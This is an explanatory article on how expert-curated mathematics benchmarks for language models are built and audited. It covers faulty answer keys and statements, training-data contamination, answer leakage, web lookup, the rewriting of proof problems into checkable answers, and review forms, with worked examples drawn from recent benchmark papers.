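# Decontamination and Answer Verification in Expert-Curated Mathematics Benchmarks for Language Models

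## What a benchmark problem consists of and how it can be faulty

A mathematics benchmark is a set of problems with stored answers. Researchers give the problems to language models (programs such as GPT or Claude, trained on large amounts of text) to measure and compare their abilities. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level problems, collected from contest pages and a competition mathematics website. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects, including mathematics. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has 338 original problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

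A score on any of these benchmarks comes from comparing the model's answers with the stored ones. If a stored answer is wrong, or a question has no single answer, the comparison on that problem no longer measures mathematical ability. Even carefully constructed benchmarks can have these faults. The second version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### An item and its score

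An item is one benchmark problem with everything attached to it. Here is a short invented one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | How many positive integers up to 100 are divisible by 3, by 5 or by both? |
| Reference answer | 47 |
| Reference solution | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Adding them counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |
| Grading rule | Accept any expression equal to the integer 47. |

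The model receives only the problem statement. Its answer counts as right if it matches the reference answer, or key. The reference solution is the derivation meant to justify the key. Many datasets also include labels such as the field of mathematics, the difficulty and the contest the problem came from.

In *HLE-Verified*, a re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly divide each item into a problem, a final answer and a rationale. They point out that standard scoring uses only the problem and the answer. An error confined to the rationale therefore does not change any model's score, but it removes the main reason for trusting the answer key.

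To run the test, a researcher sends each statement to the model and tells it to put the final answer in a fixed place, often inside a "boxed" command in the typesetting language LaTeX. In FrontierMath, the model instead submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or a second language model (an LLM judge), then compares the answer with the key. A match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so a model with 130 matches on 200 items scores 65%. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, some evaluators repeat the test. Zhai and colleagues ran every item five times and averaged the results.

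### Why most benchmarks ask for an answer and not a proof

Grading a model on a single number leaves out proofs, where mathematicians spend much of their effort, but it is practical. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) explains why, drawing on the experience of running tests on a platform called MathArena. A program can check a final answer automatically, and problems with short answers are easy to collect in quantity. A proof usually needs an expert reader, who is slow and expensive. An LLM judge saves the expert's time but introduces biases, including a preference for its own output.

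Formal proof avoids this problem because the model writes its argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust a reader. But writing formal proofs is harder, and recent systems built for it can cost over $50 per problem. On MathArena's September 2026 editions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to 91.5% of questions drawn from recent research papers, and a valid Lean proof for 35.8% of a separate set of formal statements. Because the two sets contain different problems, the gap only roughly indicates how much harder formal proof is.

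Grading only final answers also has a drawback, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out: a model can earn full credit with a bad argument. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders read the arguments behind correct final answers and found that only 59.5% of those from OpenAI's o3 model came with a correct proof. Other models with similar answer scores did much better, so the answer scores did not show a real difference between the models. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, is less critical and concludes that final answers are a useful stand-in, although human grading gives a finer picture. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the 40 questions that also had a final answer, and produced complete proofs for an estimated 49% of the benchmark.

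Grading by comparison with one stored value also has a less noticed drawback. An expert who reads a proof may notice that the question itself is faulty, but a comparison cannot reveal this, so the grade depends entirely on the statement, the key and the comparison being right.

### Four kinds of fault

A question is well-posed if it states everything it needs and has exactly one correct answer, up to equivalent forms. Without the word "positive", the invented item would not be well-posed, since infinitely many negative integers would also qualify. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases, found when a mathematician on the team read every statement in Omni-MATH twice. One item asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, but the dataset has no figure. GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the diagram.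 The grader compared this reply with the key, 23, and marked it wrong. Zhai and colleagues list other faults: ambiguous wording, a false premise, a conflict with established theory, and notation errors that change the meaning.

The reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the writer of the invented item forgets to subtract the multiples of 15 and stores 53. Every model that counts correctly is then marked wrong. A reference answer can also list only correct solutions but omit others. One Omni-MATH item asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². Its reference answer consists of (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 · 17, and there are infinitely many solutions. GPT-5 described the full family, but an LLM judge told to treat the reference answer as correct marked its answer wrong.

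Answer keys seem to be faulty more often than questions, at least in mathematics. Among the mathematics items of Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues could not approve as released, more than 92% of the problem statements were valid, but 36.8% of the answers were wrong.

The fault can also lie in the grader, which may compare an answer with the key incorrectly even when the question and the key are both sound. A program that looks for the exact text "47" will reject "47 integers". In Omni-MATH, the key to a problem about a conical flask is 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number over a common denominator, and the benchmark's own LLM judge rejected it. Graders also accept wrong answers.

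An item can also be faulty because the model saw it during training. Even if every part of the item is correct and the grader works perfectly, the model can then produce the answer, 47, from memory without counting anything. Unlike the other faults, this one depends on the model as well as the item, so an item that is worthless for testing one model can be a fair test of another.

### Contamination, answer leakage and lookup

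A model can reach the right answer in several ways without doing the intended mathematics. Published work uses the names for these ways interchangeably, and "leakage" can mean almost any of them. In practice, the important difference between them is where the answer comes from.

A benchmark problem is contaminated when the model's training data contains the problem, a close variant of it or its solution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. When given only the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the model Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, turned the same opening into a different question.

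The definition is less clear than this example suggests. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls it surprisingly difficult to define exactly when an item is contaminated, and proposes looking for the items on which a model actually gains an undue benefit. A controlled experiment by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) makes it fairly clear that this benefit can be pure recall. They trained small models on text containing varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set, and scores rose through memorisation rather than any general improvement in mathematics.

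Answer leakage is a fault in the item itself, in which the statement or a file supplied with it reveals the answer. This would happen if a copying error pasted the reference solution under the invented question, or if the last line of a data file held the count. Ballon and colleagues found problems in Omni-MATH whose statements contained their solutions, and marked them for deletion. Leakage affects every model that takes the test, including one that has never seen the item.

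Lookup happens when a model with web access finds a published solution during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, and a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed.

Whether a problem is faulty because its answer can be looked up depends on the rules of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lets models search the web and look up papers, since its problems are not public. Dekoninck and colleagues block internet access for MathArena because its questions come from public papers, where a search could find the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such lookup "search-time contamination" and found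 that it inflated scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions. The effect in mathematics may well differ.

### What the faults do to a score

Let r be the share of faulty items in a benchmark, and let p be the share of sound items that a model solves. On a faulty item the model still has some chance g of matching the faulty key. Its score is then

score = (1 − r)p + rg.

With r = 0.1, p = 0.9 and g = 0, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a model that solves 90% of the sound problems appears to solve only 81% of the benchmark. With the same r and g, a model that solves every sound problem would score 0.90, the maximum.

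*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for p, giving p = (score − rg)/(1 − r), for use on benchmarks known to contain some errors. If g is the same for two models, the faulty items shrink the gap between their scores to 1 − r times the gap in p, but don't change which model ranks higher.

The re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam gives some evidence on whether g is close to zero. Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues later repaired. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those items and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole benchmark. Dividing the second gain by the first implies that the repaired items made up about a quarter of the test. However, Zhai and colleagues used model outputs as supporting evidence when they chose the repairs, which may have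 tilted the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

The value of g also varies between models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) measured how often models agree with labels that are probably wrong. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) agreed with them 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with contamination, or with tuning aimed at the benchmark. At r = 0.1, this difference would change the score by 4 points. It appeared on benchmarks where the task is to pick the best of several responses, but not on the mathematics questions in the same study. In mathematics, a high g is more likely to come from a shared mistake. If the stored key is 53, a weak model that also fails to subtract the multiples of 15 gets the point, and a strong model that subtracts them does not.

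Memorised items push the other way. If a model has memorised a share k of the items and solves a share p of the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)p.

If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the problems (k = 0.2) and can solve half of the rest (p = 0.5), its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, ten percentage points above its real ability. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that the model recalls every memorised answer correctly.

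The two errors cancel only by coincidence. If a benchmark has 10% faulty items (and g = 0) and a model has memorised another 10%, the score is 0.1 + 0.8p. The errors cancel exactly when p = 0.5, but when p = 0.9 the score is 0.82, which is eight points too low.

Comparisons between models are affected more, because r is the same for every model while k varies. Suppose again that 10% of the items are faulty, and that one model has memorised nothing and solves 60% of the sound items. It scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A second model has memorised 20% of the items, all of them sound, and solves half of the other sound ones. It scores 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is higher, although it solves a smaller share of the sound items it has not memorised. Both faults can also occur in the same item, in which case a model that has memorised the wrong key gets credit for repeating it.

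Since no correction to the total is reliable, benchmark developers have to deal with the faults item by item. They first rewrite each problem so that it has one checkable answer. Experts then review the question, and someone who has not seen the answer key solves it independently. Automated checks look for broken notation, missing content and answers given away. Developers then search for the problem in public text and training data, take measures to keep it unseen, and test whether a model has seen it anyway. They test the grader before any scores appear, and continue to audit and correct the benchmark after release. One reason for this order is to avoid repeating work, because even a small change of wording can change the answer, and a problem edited late has to go back to the solvers.

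## Rewriting problems so that each has one checkable answer

Benchmark problems come from experts who write new ones, from past competitions and from published theorems. An expert writing a new problem, as for FrontierMath, can choose a question with one computable answer from the start. Competition problems are easier to collect and usually have published solutions, but they were written for human markers who can read a proof or for multiple-choice answer sheets. A theorem in a research paper is a statement rather than a question. Someone has to rewrite much of this material before a grader can compare a model's answer with a key.

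Many problems may need rewriting. In *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) collected more than 640,000 problems from public datasets to train models on. Their filters flagged about 117,000 as multiple choice, 88,000 as questions with several parts and 40,500 as proofs. These counts are probably too high because the filters were deliberately strict, and some problems matched more than one filter.

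Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, set out the rules they used to make answers checkable in IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The question should ask for one number, not a list, and name the unit, for example "in degrees". The stored answer should be as simple as possible. Yes/no questions are best avoided, since a model can guess the answer.

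### Turning a proof into a value

Most olympiad problems ask for a proof. To convert one, the rewriter finds a quantity whose value the theorem establishes, removes that value from the statement and asks for it. One geometry problem in IMO-AnswerBench asked for a proof that a certain angle is 45°. The new version renames every point and asks for a third of the angle in degrees, so the answer is 15.

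If the theorem describes a family of solutions, the rewriter can ask for a count or a sum. One original problem asks for all integers m ≥ 2 with a certain property, and the answer is "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such m lie between 2 and 2000, inclusive. That range contains 999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2, so the answer is 1009. Luong and colleagues also rewrote a problem that asked whether any integer n has a certain property. They altered the property slightly and asked for the smallest such n, which is 3.

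A short theorem shows how this rewriting can go wrong. Suppose the source problem asks for a proof that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it cannot be p. So 24 divides (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1. Here are four ways to turn this theorem into a question whose answer is 24 or "yes".

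| Rewritten question | Correct answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest integer that divides p² − 1 for every prime p > 3? | 24 | None, but small cases give the answer away |
| What is the largest integer that divides p² − 1 for every prime p? | 1 | The rewriter dropped the condition p > 3. Since p = 2 gives 3 and p = 3 gives 8, no larger integer divides both, and the key 24 is wrong |
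| Which integer greater than 1 divides p² − 1 for every prime p > 3? | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24 | Without the word "largest", seven answers are correct |
| Does 24 divide p² − 1 for every prime p > 3? | Yes | A coin toss is right half the time |

A model can answer even the first version without the mathematics in the proof. It can compute p² − 1 for p = 5, 7 and 11, get 24, 48 and 120, and notice that 24 divides all of them. This gives the right answer without showing that the pattern holds for every prime greater than 3. Asking instead how many positive integers always divide p² − 1 changes the answer to 8, but this does not help much, because a model can find 8 from the same three values.

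*RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025) rewrites 335 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) so that each has a single integer answer, which a program can grade by comparing two strings. One of the rewritten problems has the wrong answer in its key. The original concerns an n × n table whose entry in row i and column j is ij/(n + 1), rounded down, and the published solution shows that the entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4 exactly when n + 1 is prime. The new version asks for the smallest non-prime n with this property, and the answer in the key is 4. The correct answer is 1, because 1 is not prime and the table's single entry is 0, which matches the formula. The rewriter presumably meant "composite", which excludes 1.

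Chen and colleagues checked their answers against sources that cover the problems' original wording, so the checks could not catch errors introduced by the later rewriting. For the 236 problems from the IMO's shortlist booklets, they relied on the official solutions. For the 99 from contest papers, which have no official key, they required the same answer from at least two of three community sources. They settled disagreements by hand, usually by dropping the problem.

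RIMO also shows how common guessable answers can become. The key is 0 or 1 in 96 of its 335 items, and about two-thirds of those are in effect true/false questions, such as whether two circles have a common point. All ten models that Chen and colleagues tested did better on these items than on the whole set, by 8 to 30 percentage points. Qwen3-8B scored 67% on them and 37% overall. Some of these problems may be easier, but guessing clearly matters. At least 48 of the 96 items must share the same key, so always answering with the more common digit would score at least 14% on the whole benchmark, close to the weakest model's 15.8%.

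### Turning multiple choice into an open answer

Listing answer options helps a model that cannot solve the problem. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and added four options to each. The model then got 33.8% right, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. It did worse with ten options than with four, and worst with none.

Some multiple-choice questions can be rewritten just by deleting the options. "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" works as well without them, and the answer is 2 + 3 + 5 + 67 = 77. But a question asking which of five listed numbers is prime makes no sense without the list.

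Albalak and colleagues automated the conversion with the language model Llama-3.1-405B and published the results as Big-Math-Reformulated. The model first extracted the important facts from each question and planned the new version, including the form of the answer. It then wrote the open question. Next, it checked whether the new question still limited the possible answers, had lost or gained information, or depended on the old options. Finally, it checked that nothing from the earlier steps was missing. One question that failed was originally a comparison of two products, with the options "greater", "equal", "less" and "cannot be determined". The new version required one of the signs >, < or = as the answer, so the model classified it as still effectively multiple choice.

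This left 88,983 questions. Albalak and colleagues then had the same model try each one three times and a much smaller model try it eight times. They kept a question only if at least one attempt matched the key, and dropped those that the small model always solved. That removed 45% of the questions, and further filters left 47,010. Nobody solved the questions by hand, so agreement between a model and the key is the main evidence that the keys are still correct after the conversion. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that this check is imperfect, because a model can reach the same wrong answer as the key or have memorized the problem in training. The rule also discards sound problems that are too hard for both models. That may not matter for a training set like Big-Math, but a benchmark would lose the problems that best separate strong models.

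### Changing the numbers or the wording

A problem that already has one checkable answer may still need rewriting if models have probably seen it. Luong and colleagues call this rewriting "robustification". Experts or language models rewrote the problems in IMO-AnswerBench by paraphrasing them, renaming objects, changing numbers, adding irrelevant details or restating the problem in an equivalent form. A panel of IMO medallists and mathematicians vetted all the problems.

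One original problem asks for the maximum of x + y + z, where x, y and z are positive numbers with 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The rewriter substituted x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The new problem asks for the maximum of a + b + c, which equals x + y + z. However, its equation, a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b), contains a factor of 2 that the substitution does not produce, and this factor raises the maximum from 4 to 8. If a rewriter changes a constant like this and keeps the old answer, the new problem's answer key will be wrong.

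Another original problem is to find the largest possible value of m in terms of n. The new version sets n = 25, which makes the answer a number and, according to Luong and colleagues, makes the pattern harder to guess. It also adds a set of 50 random integers and the function f(x) = x² + 2x + 1, both irrelevant to the problem.

Luong and colleagues ran five models on both versions of the benchmark, eight times each.

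| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 71.4% | 67.9% | −3.5 |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% | −2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% | −1.8 |

Every model did slightly worse overall on the rewritten problems. A fall of 3.5 points amounts to 14 of the 400 problems. Luong and colleagues mention a gap as high as 11.2% for o4-mini, but their detailed results show no fall larger than 6.3 points for that model in any branch of mathematics. Some scores rose, including Grok 4's in number theory, from 78.3% to 80.9%. The models may have remembered some of the original problems, which is why researchers also use rewritten problems to test for memorisation. But irrelevant details also make a problem harder, and a faulty rewriting lowers the score too.

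Having a model only reword a question seems fairly safe. For *Harder Is Better* (2026), a model compared samples of 100 original and reworded questions for each of three types of rewording, and judged that 97% to 99% still had the same answer. Rewriting is less reliable on hard problems. *RePro* (2026) found that the answer keys from two earlier automatic methods were about 90% correct on the easiest competition problems and 75–80% correct on the hardest. Models can also introduce new writing errors when they fix old ones, as they often did in *BenchMarker* (2026), which covers general multiple-choice questions and not mathematics.

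### Swapping a given and the answer

A rewriter can also reverse a problem by making one of its given numbers the unknown. The answer to the new problem is that number, so it is already known. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A program hides one number in the problem and adds the original answer as a fact, and Gemini-3-Flash then rewrites the result as a natural question about the hidden number.

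Rewriting a problem can give it more than one correct answer, as the invented counting problem with the answer 47 shows. Making its upper limit, 100, the unknown gives this question: "Exactly 47 of the positive integers up to N are divisible by 3, by 5 or by both. What is N?" The intended answer is 100, but 101 is also correct because it is divisible by neither 3 nor 5. Asking for the smallest N leaves 100 as the only correct answer.

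To catch such cases, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash solve each new question. The model could also report that the question had several answers or gave its answer away. A program then compared the model's solution with the hidden number, and if any check failed, the process started again. One rejected question asked how many ways 7 people can sit at a round table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. Even with the 3 hidden, a reader could find it by counting the names.

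Between 93% and 100% of the problems from six benchmarks ended up with an accepted rewriting. No person reviewed the rewritings, and the same model wrote and checked the questions, so its weaknesses affect both steps. If the checker answered 100 to the question about N because 100 is a round number, it would accept the faulty version. The check also discards sound problems that Gemini-3-Flash cannot solve, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

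The reversed problems are not consistently harder or easier than the originals. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 56.8% on the original problems to 37.5% on the reversed ones. Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the 2025 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, so some of these changes are noise, but a reversed problem is clearly a different problem from the original.

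### Turning a theorem into a computed instance

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, started from theorems in recent papers and used language models for most of the work. The models sorted about 400 articles by field, picked out theorems that give a way to compute something, and turned two or three per paper into templates, 891 in total. Each template has a question with a blank, the values allowed in the blank, and a formula for the answer. A model then turned each template into a Python program that chooses a value, fills in the blank and computes the answer.

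One template uses a theorem about networks of permutations. Each point in the network is one ordering of n objects, and a line joins two orderings if a single cycle through all n objects turns one into the other. The "energy" of the network is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix, the table that records which points are joined. By the theorem, if n is prime, the energy is 2ⁿ⁻¹ × (n − 1)!. For n = 3, the network is two separate triangles, each with eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1, so the energy is 4 + 4 = 8, which matches the formula's 2² × 2! = 8. The program set n = 181, so the answer key is 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, a number with 384 digits.

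Nobody could guess that key, and the program will not make arithmetic errors, but the program only evaluates the formula that a model copied from the paper. If the model misread the theorem or left out a condition, every problem from that template has a wrong key. Small inconsistencies also get through. In the network template, one field allows n to be only 5, 7, 11 or 13, while another allows any prime from 5 to 400, and the program used the wider range. This is harmless because the theorem covers every prime.

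Experts solved 100 randomly chosen problems without seeing the answer keys, and their answers matched the keys on 98. With a sample this small, the true share of faulty problems could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

Ma and colleagues also removed every problem that all five of their test models solved. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it cannot remove a problem with a wrong key, because models that solve it correctly do not match the key. The remaining wrong keys are probably concentrated among the problems labelled "hard", which at most one of the five models got right and which make up 51.7% of the benchmark. Albalak and colleagues' rule removes most wrong keys, but also the hardest sound problems.

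The method also requires a theorem that gives a formula or a construction, which excludes theorems that only prove that something exists.

### Whether rewriting changes what is tested

Critics can object that a rewritten problem no longer tests what the original did. A proof problem tests whether the solver can justify a stated conclusion, and grading only the final answer doesn't test this. Luong and colleagues give an example from their separate set of proof problems, in which the solver must find all functions g of a certain kind with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but the response would earn little or nothing in a competition that marks proofs.

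Models can rank differently on the two skills. Chen and colleagues tested three small models on both RIMO and a companion set of 456 proof problems. Qwen3-8B did best on the integer answers, followed by InternLM3-8B and then Mathstral-7B. The order was reversed on the proofs. However, all three did badly on the proofs, which an LLM judge marked, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

Finding an answer is a skill worth measuring separately from writing a proof. *MathAdv* (2026) turns proof problems into questions with a direct answer to test whether a model that fails to write a formal proof can still solve the mathematics. Rewriting can also add a task that the original lacked. The original geometry problem gave the angle as 45°, but the solver must find it in the new version.

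Rewriters can also limit how much a problem changes. *RIDE* (2025) compares versions of a problem by whether they test the same core skill, are clear and solvable, reveal no intermediate results and are at least as hard as the original. These rules work best when the original problem already asks for a value, such as a maximum or a count, because the rewriter then changes only the form of the answer.

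The objection is much stronger for pure proof problems, though the rewriter can sometimes choose a quantity that is hard to guess. One IMO-AnswerBench original asks for all lists of 2,025 positive integers that satisfy a condition, and the new version asks for the sum of the list, which is 4,151,879,777. A model could still work out the pattern from shorter lists, but it would have to get the pattern right. The theorem about p² − 1 has no such quantity, because a model can get the answer from the first prime the theorem covers. That theorem belongs in a benchmark that grades proofs.

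## Expert review of the questions

An expert reviewer next decides whether each new or rewritten question is well-posed. The reviewer often sees the reference answer and solution too, but checking that the answer is correct requires solving the question independently.

### What a reviewer must decide

No research-level question can define everything it uses, so reviewers need a rule about what a statement may leave out. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) offer a sensible one in *ResearchMath-14K*. They used language models to collect 14,056 research problems from papers and problem lists to train other models, and asked mathematicians to review a sample. The reviewers had to imagine a specialist in the field who can consult standard background literature but not the source paper. A statement can therefore mention Lie groups without explaining them, but it must define any symbol introduced in the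 source paper.

Questions taken from papers often break this rule. One originally read, in full, "Suppose dist(α(t), β(t)) → 0 as t → −∞." The rewritten version defines α and β as geodesics (the curved-space equivalent of straight lines) in a certain type of space, and the question is whether the distance between them must grow without limit as t → ∞. Even after rewriting, a question about random graphs still relied on the output of a "standard recursive process" that only the source paper described.

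A missing assumption is harder to notice because the question still reads well. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of questions by mathematicians, includes one that asks for f(1), where f is a polynomial that satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and a second equation. The only polynomial that satisfies the first equation is 5x + 5, so the answer is 10. If a rewriter kept only that equation and dropped the word "polynomial", f(x) = 5x + 5 + c · 2ˣ would also work for every number c, and f(1) could be any number.

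Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from the wording alone whether a question has a single answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. One describes the shortest matrices with a certain property and asks for the weight enumerator of "a code generated by such a G". A weight enumerator counts the words of a code by their number of nonzero entries. The question has a single answer only if all the shortest matrices give the same weight enumerator, and a reviewer has to do some mathematics to check this.

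Another Leipzig question requires the solver to use the notation of a named paper. The five models that first attempted it could not open the paper because they had no web access, but at least one still answered correctly.

Difficulty is the least exact of the reviewers' judgements. The Leipzig guidelines ruled out questions that are hard only because they need a long computation or because a model might misread them, for example by taking a variable called π for the number. Answers also had to be "unguessable", so that someone allowed several guesses would have no realistic chance. This was hard to achieve, and several questions turned out to have only a few possible answers. Reviewers should also describe difficulty by the mathematics a question needs, not by which models fail it, because model performance changes quickly. The best model solved 44 of the Leipzig questions in May 2026 and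 91 in September, when models could also search the web and run code.

### A review form

The form below turns these judgements into eight checks. Reviewers for ResearchMath-14K (Son et al.) rated notation, terms, assumptions, goal and sources. The checks on guessing and difficulty follow the Leipzig guidelines. "One answer" is a separate check because a question can state all its assumptions and still have two answers.

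| Check | Question for the reviewer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | Does the statement define every symbol that is not standard in the field? | α and β appear without explanation |
| Terms | Does the statement define every term that a specialist could not look up? | "The standard recursive process" |
| Assumptions | Does the statement give every condition that the answer depends on? | The word "polynomial" is missing, so f(1) can be any number |
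| One answer | Have you ruled out a second answer, including in the smallest cases? | "Smallest non-prime n", if the writer forgot that 1 is not prime |
| Goal | Is it clear what to submit and in what form? | "Describe the solutions", when the key is a count |
| Sources | Can the solver do without any figure, equation or paper that is not supplied? | "The figure shown", with no figure |
| Guessing | Is the answer safe from a few guesses or a pattern in small cases? | The largest integer that divides p² − 1 for every prime p > 3 |
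| Difficulty | Does the question need the mathematics that its author claims? | A long computation is the only obstacle |

For each check, the reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and quotes any words at fault. A finer scale would probably add little. Son and colleagues gave their ResearchMath-14K reviewers a scale from 1 to 5, but the reviewers used only 1, 3 and 5.

The form should also have an optional field for a suggested repair, since reviewers can't fix some faults without the author or the source paper. The overall verdict can follow *IMProofBench*, whose reviewers recommend a question, ask for a revision or call it unsuitable.

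Finally, the reviewer should record the time spent and whether they read the question, outlined a solution or solved it. Outlining is a useful compromise between reading and solving, and the reviewer should do it before opening the reference solution. Experts who audited two physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sketched their own approach first, then checked the statement, solution and answer, and repaired the problem or excluded it.

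### What reviewers found in ResearchMath-14K

Son and colleagues recruited four mathematics PhD students who had not helped build ResearchMath-14K. Each received about 1,000 problems in their own field and chose the ones they knew enough about to review. For each problem they reviewed, they gave the five ratings, wrote an opinion, and either described an error or said they had found none. They received $26 per review.

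Most of the 138 reviews were favourable, and 115 of them (83.3%) gave the top rating on all five points. Clarity of the goal did worst, with the top rating in 92.8% of reviews, and freedom from missing references did best, with 98.6%. Nineteen reviews (13.8%) contained notes on errors or revisions. Most of these only suggested better notation or presentation, and five (3.6% of all reviews) reported a specific defect:

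- a wrong name for a mathematical object, which the statement called a compact real Lie group when it was a complex one
- an equivalence that holds only under an assumption the statement did not make
- two conditions that the statement wrongly presented as equivalent
- an instruction that read only "or disprove" where it should have read "prove or disprove"
- a strict condition on curvature where the reviewer thought a weak one was needed, which affects whether the problem is already solved

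The 3.6% figure is weak evidence of how often questions are faulty in general. If the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. But the reviewers picked their own problems, which may have favoured clear and familiar ones, and one reviewer wrote 99 of the 138 reviews. The reviewers did not solve the problems, and most of the problems had no known solution to check. The review assessed whether a specialist could understand a statement and start work, which is a much weaker test than checking that the question has exactly one answer.

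### The Leipzig protocol

Stump and colleagues combined several kinds of check, and reported what some of them caught. Most of the writing took place at a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. A contributor first entered a question and its answer on a website. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the question with the guidelines, and then five models tried to solve it: these two, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a version of Grok. The contributor could continue only if at most three of the five were right. (Like the filter in *EternalMath*, this rule can favour questions with wrong keys.)

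The contributor then had to write out a full solution with references. Neither the models nor the other contributors saw it. Its only purpose was to make the contributor think the question through. In several cases, contributors found a mistake while writing the solution and corrected their answer.

Three audit stages followed:

| Stage | Who checked | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All contributors, who could see every question and the models' attempts | Minor and some major errors "in several cases" |
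| 2 | A language model, which looked for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning | 16 possible problems, which led to 12 revised statements, mostly with minor changes, and 3 removed questions |
| 3 | The original authors, who looked again at questions that no model had solved | No separate count |

Models continued to attempt the questions during the audit, and their attempts led the authors to correct four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth differed from both the original answer and the model's.

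Four wrong answers in 100 questions is a low number for research-level mathematics. However, the written solutions, the first five models, the other contributors and the language model's review had all failed to reveal them. The authors found them only by looking at disagreements after stronger models had solved the questions repeatedly.

### Why reading finds fewer faults than solving

A reviewer who reads a question next to its solution tends to follow the author's reasoning and share the author's unstated assumptions. A reviewer who solves the question from the statement alone has to interpret each phrase, and may read it differently from the author and get a different answer, which exposes the fault. For example, the question about the smallest non-prime n looks fine to a reviewer who also thinks of 4 as the first non-prime number, but one who starts from n = 1 finds the mistake immediately.

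*Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes a 2011 study by Zerr and Zerr in which students reviewed each other's proofs. The reviewers judged 38% of the 52 incorrect first drafts to be correct and fully addressed the problems in only 35%. Professional mathematicians presumably do better, though they also review harder material.

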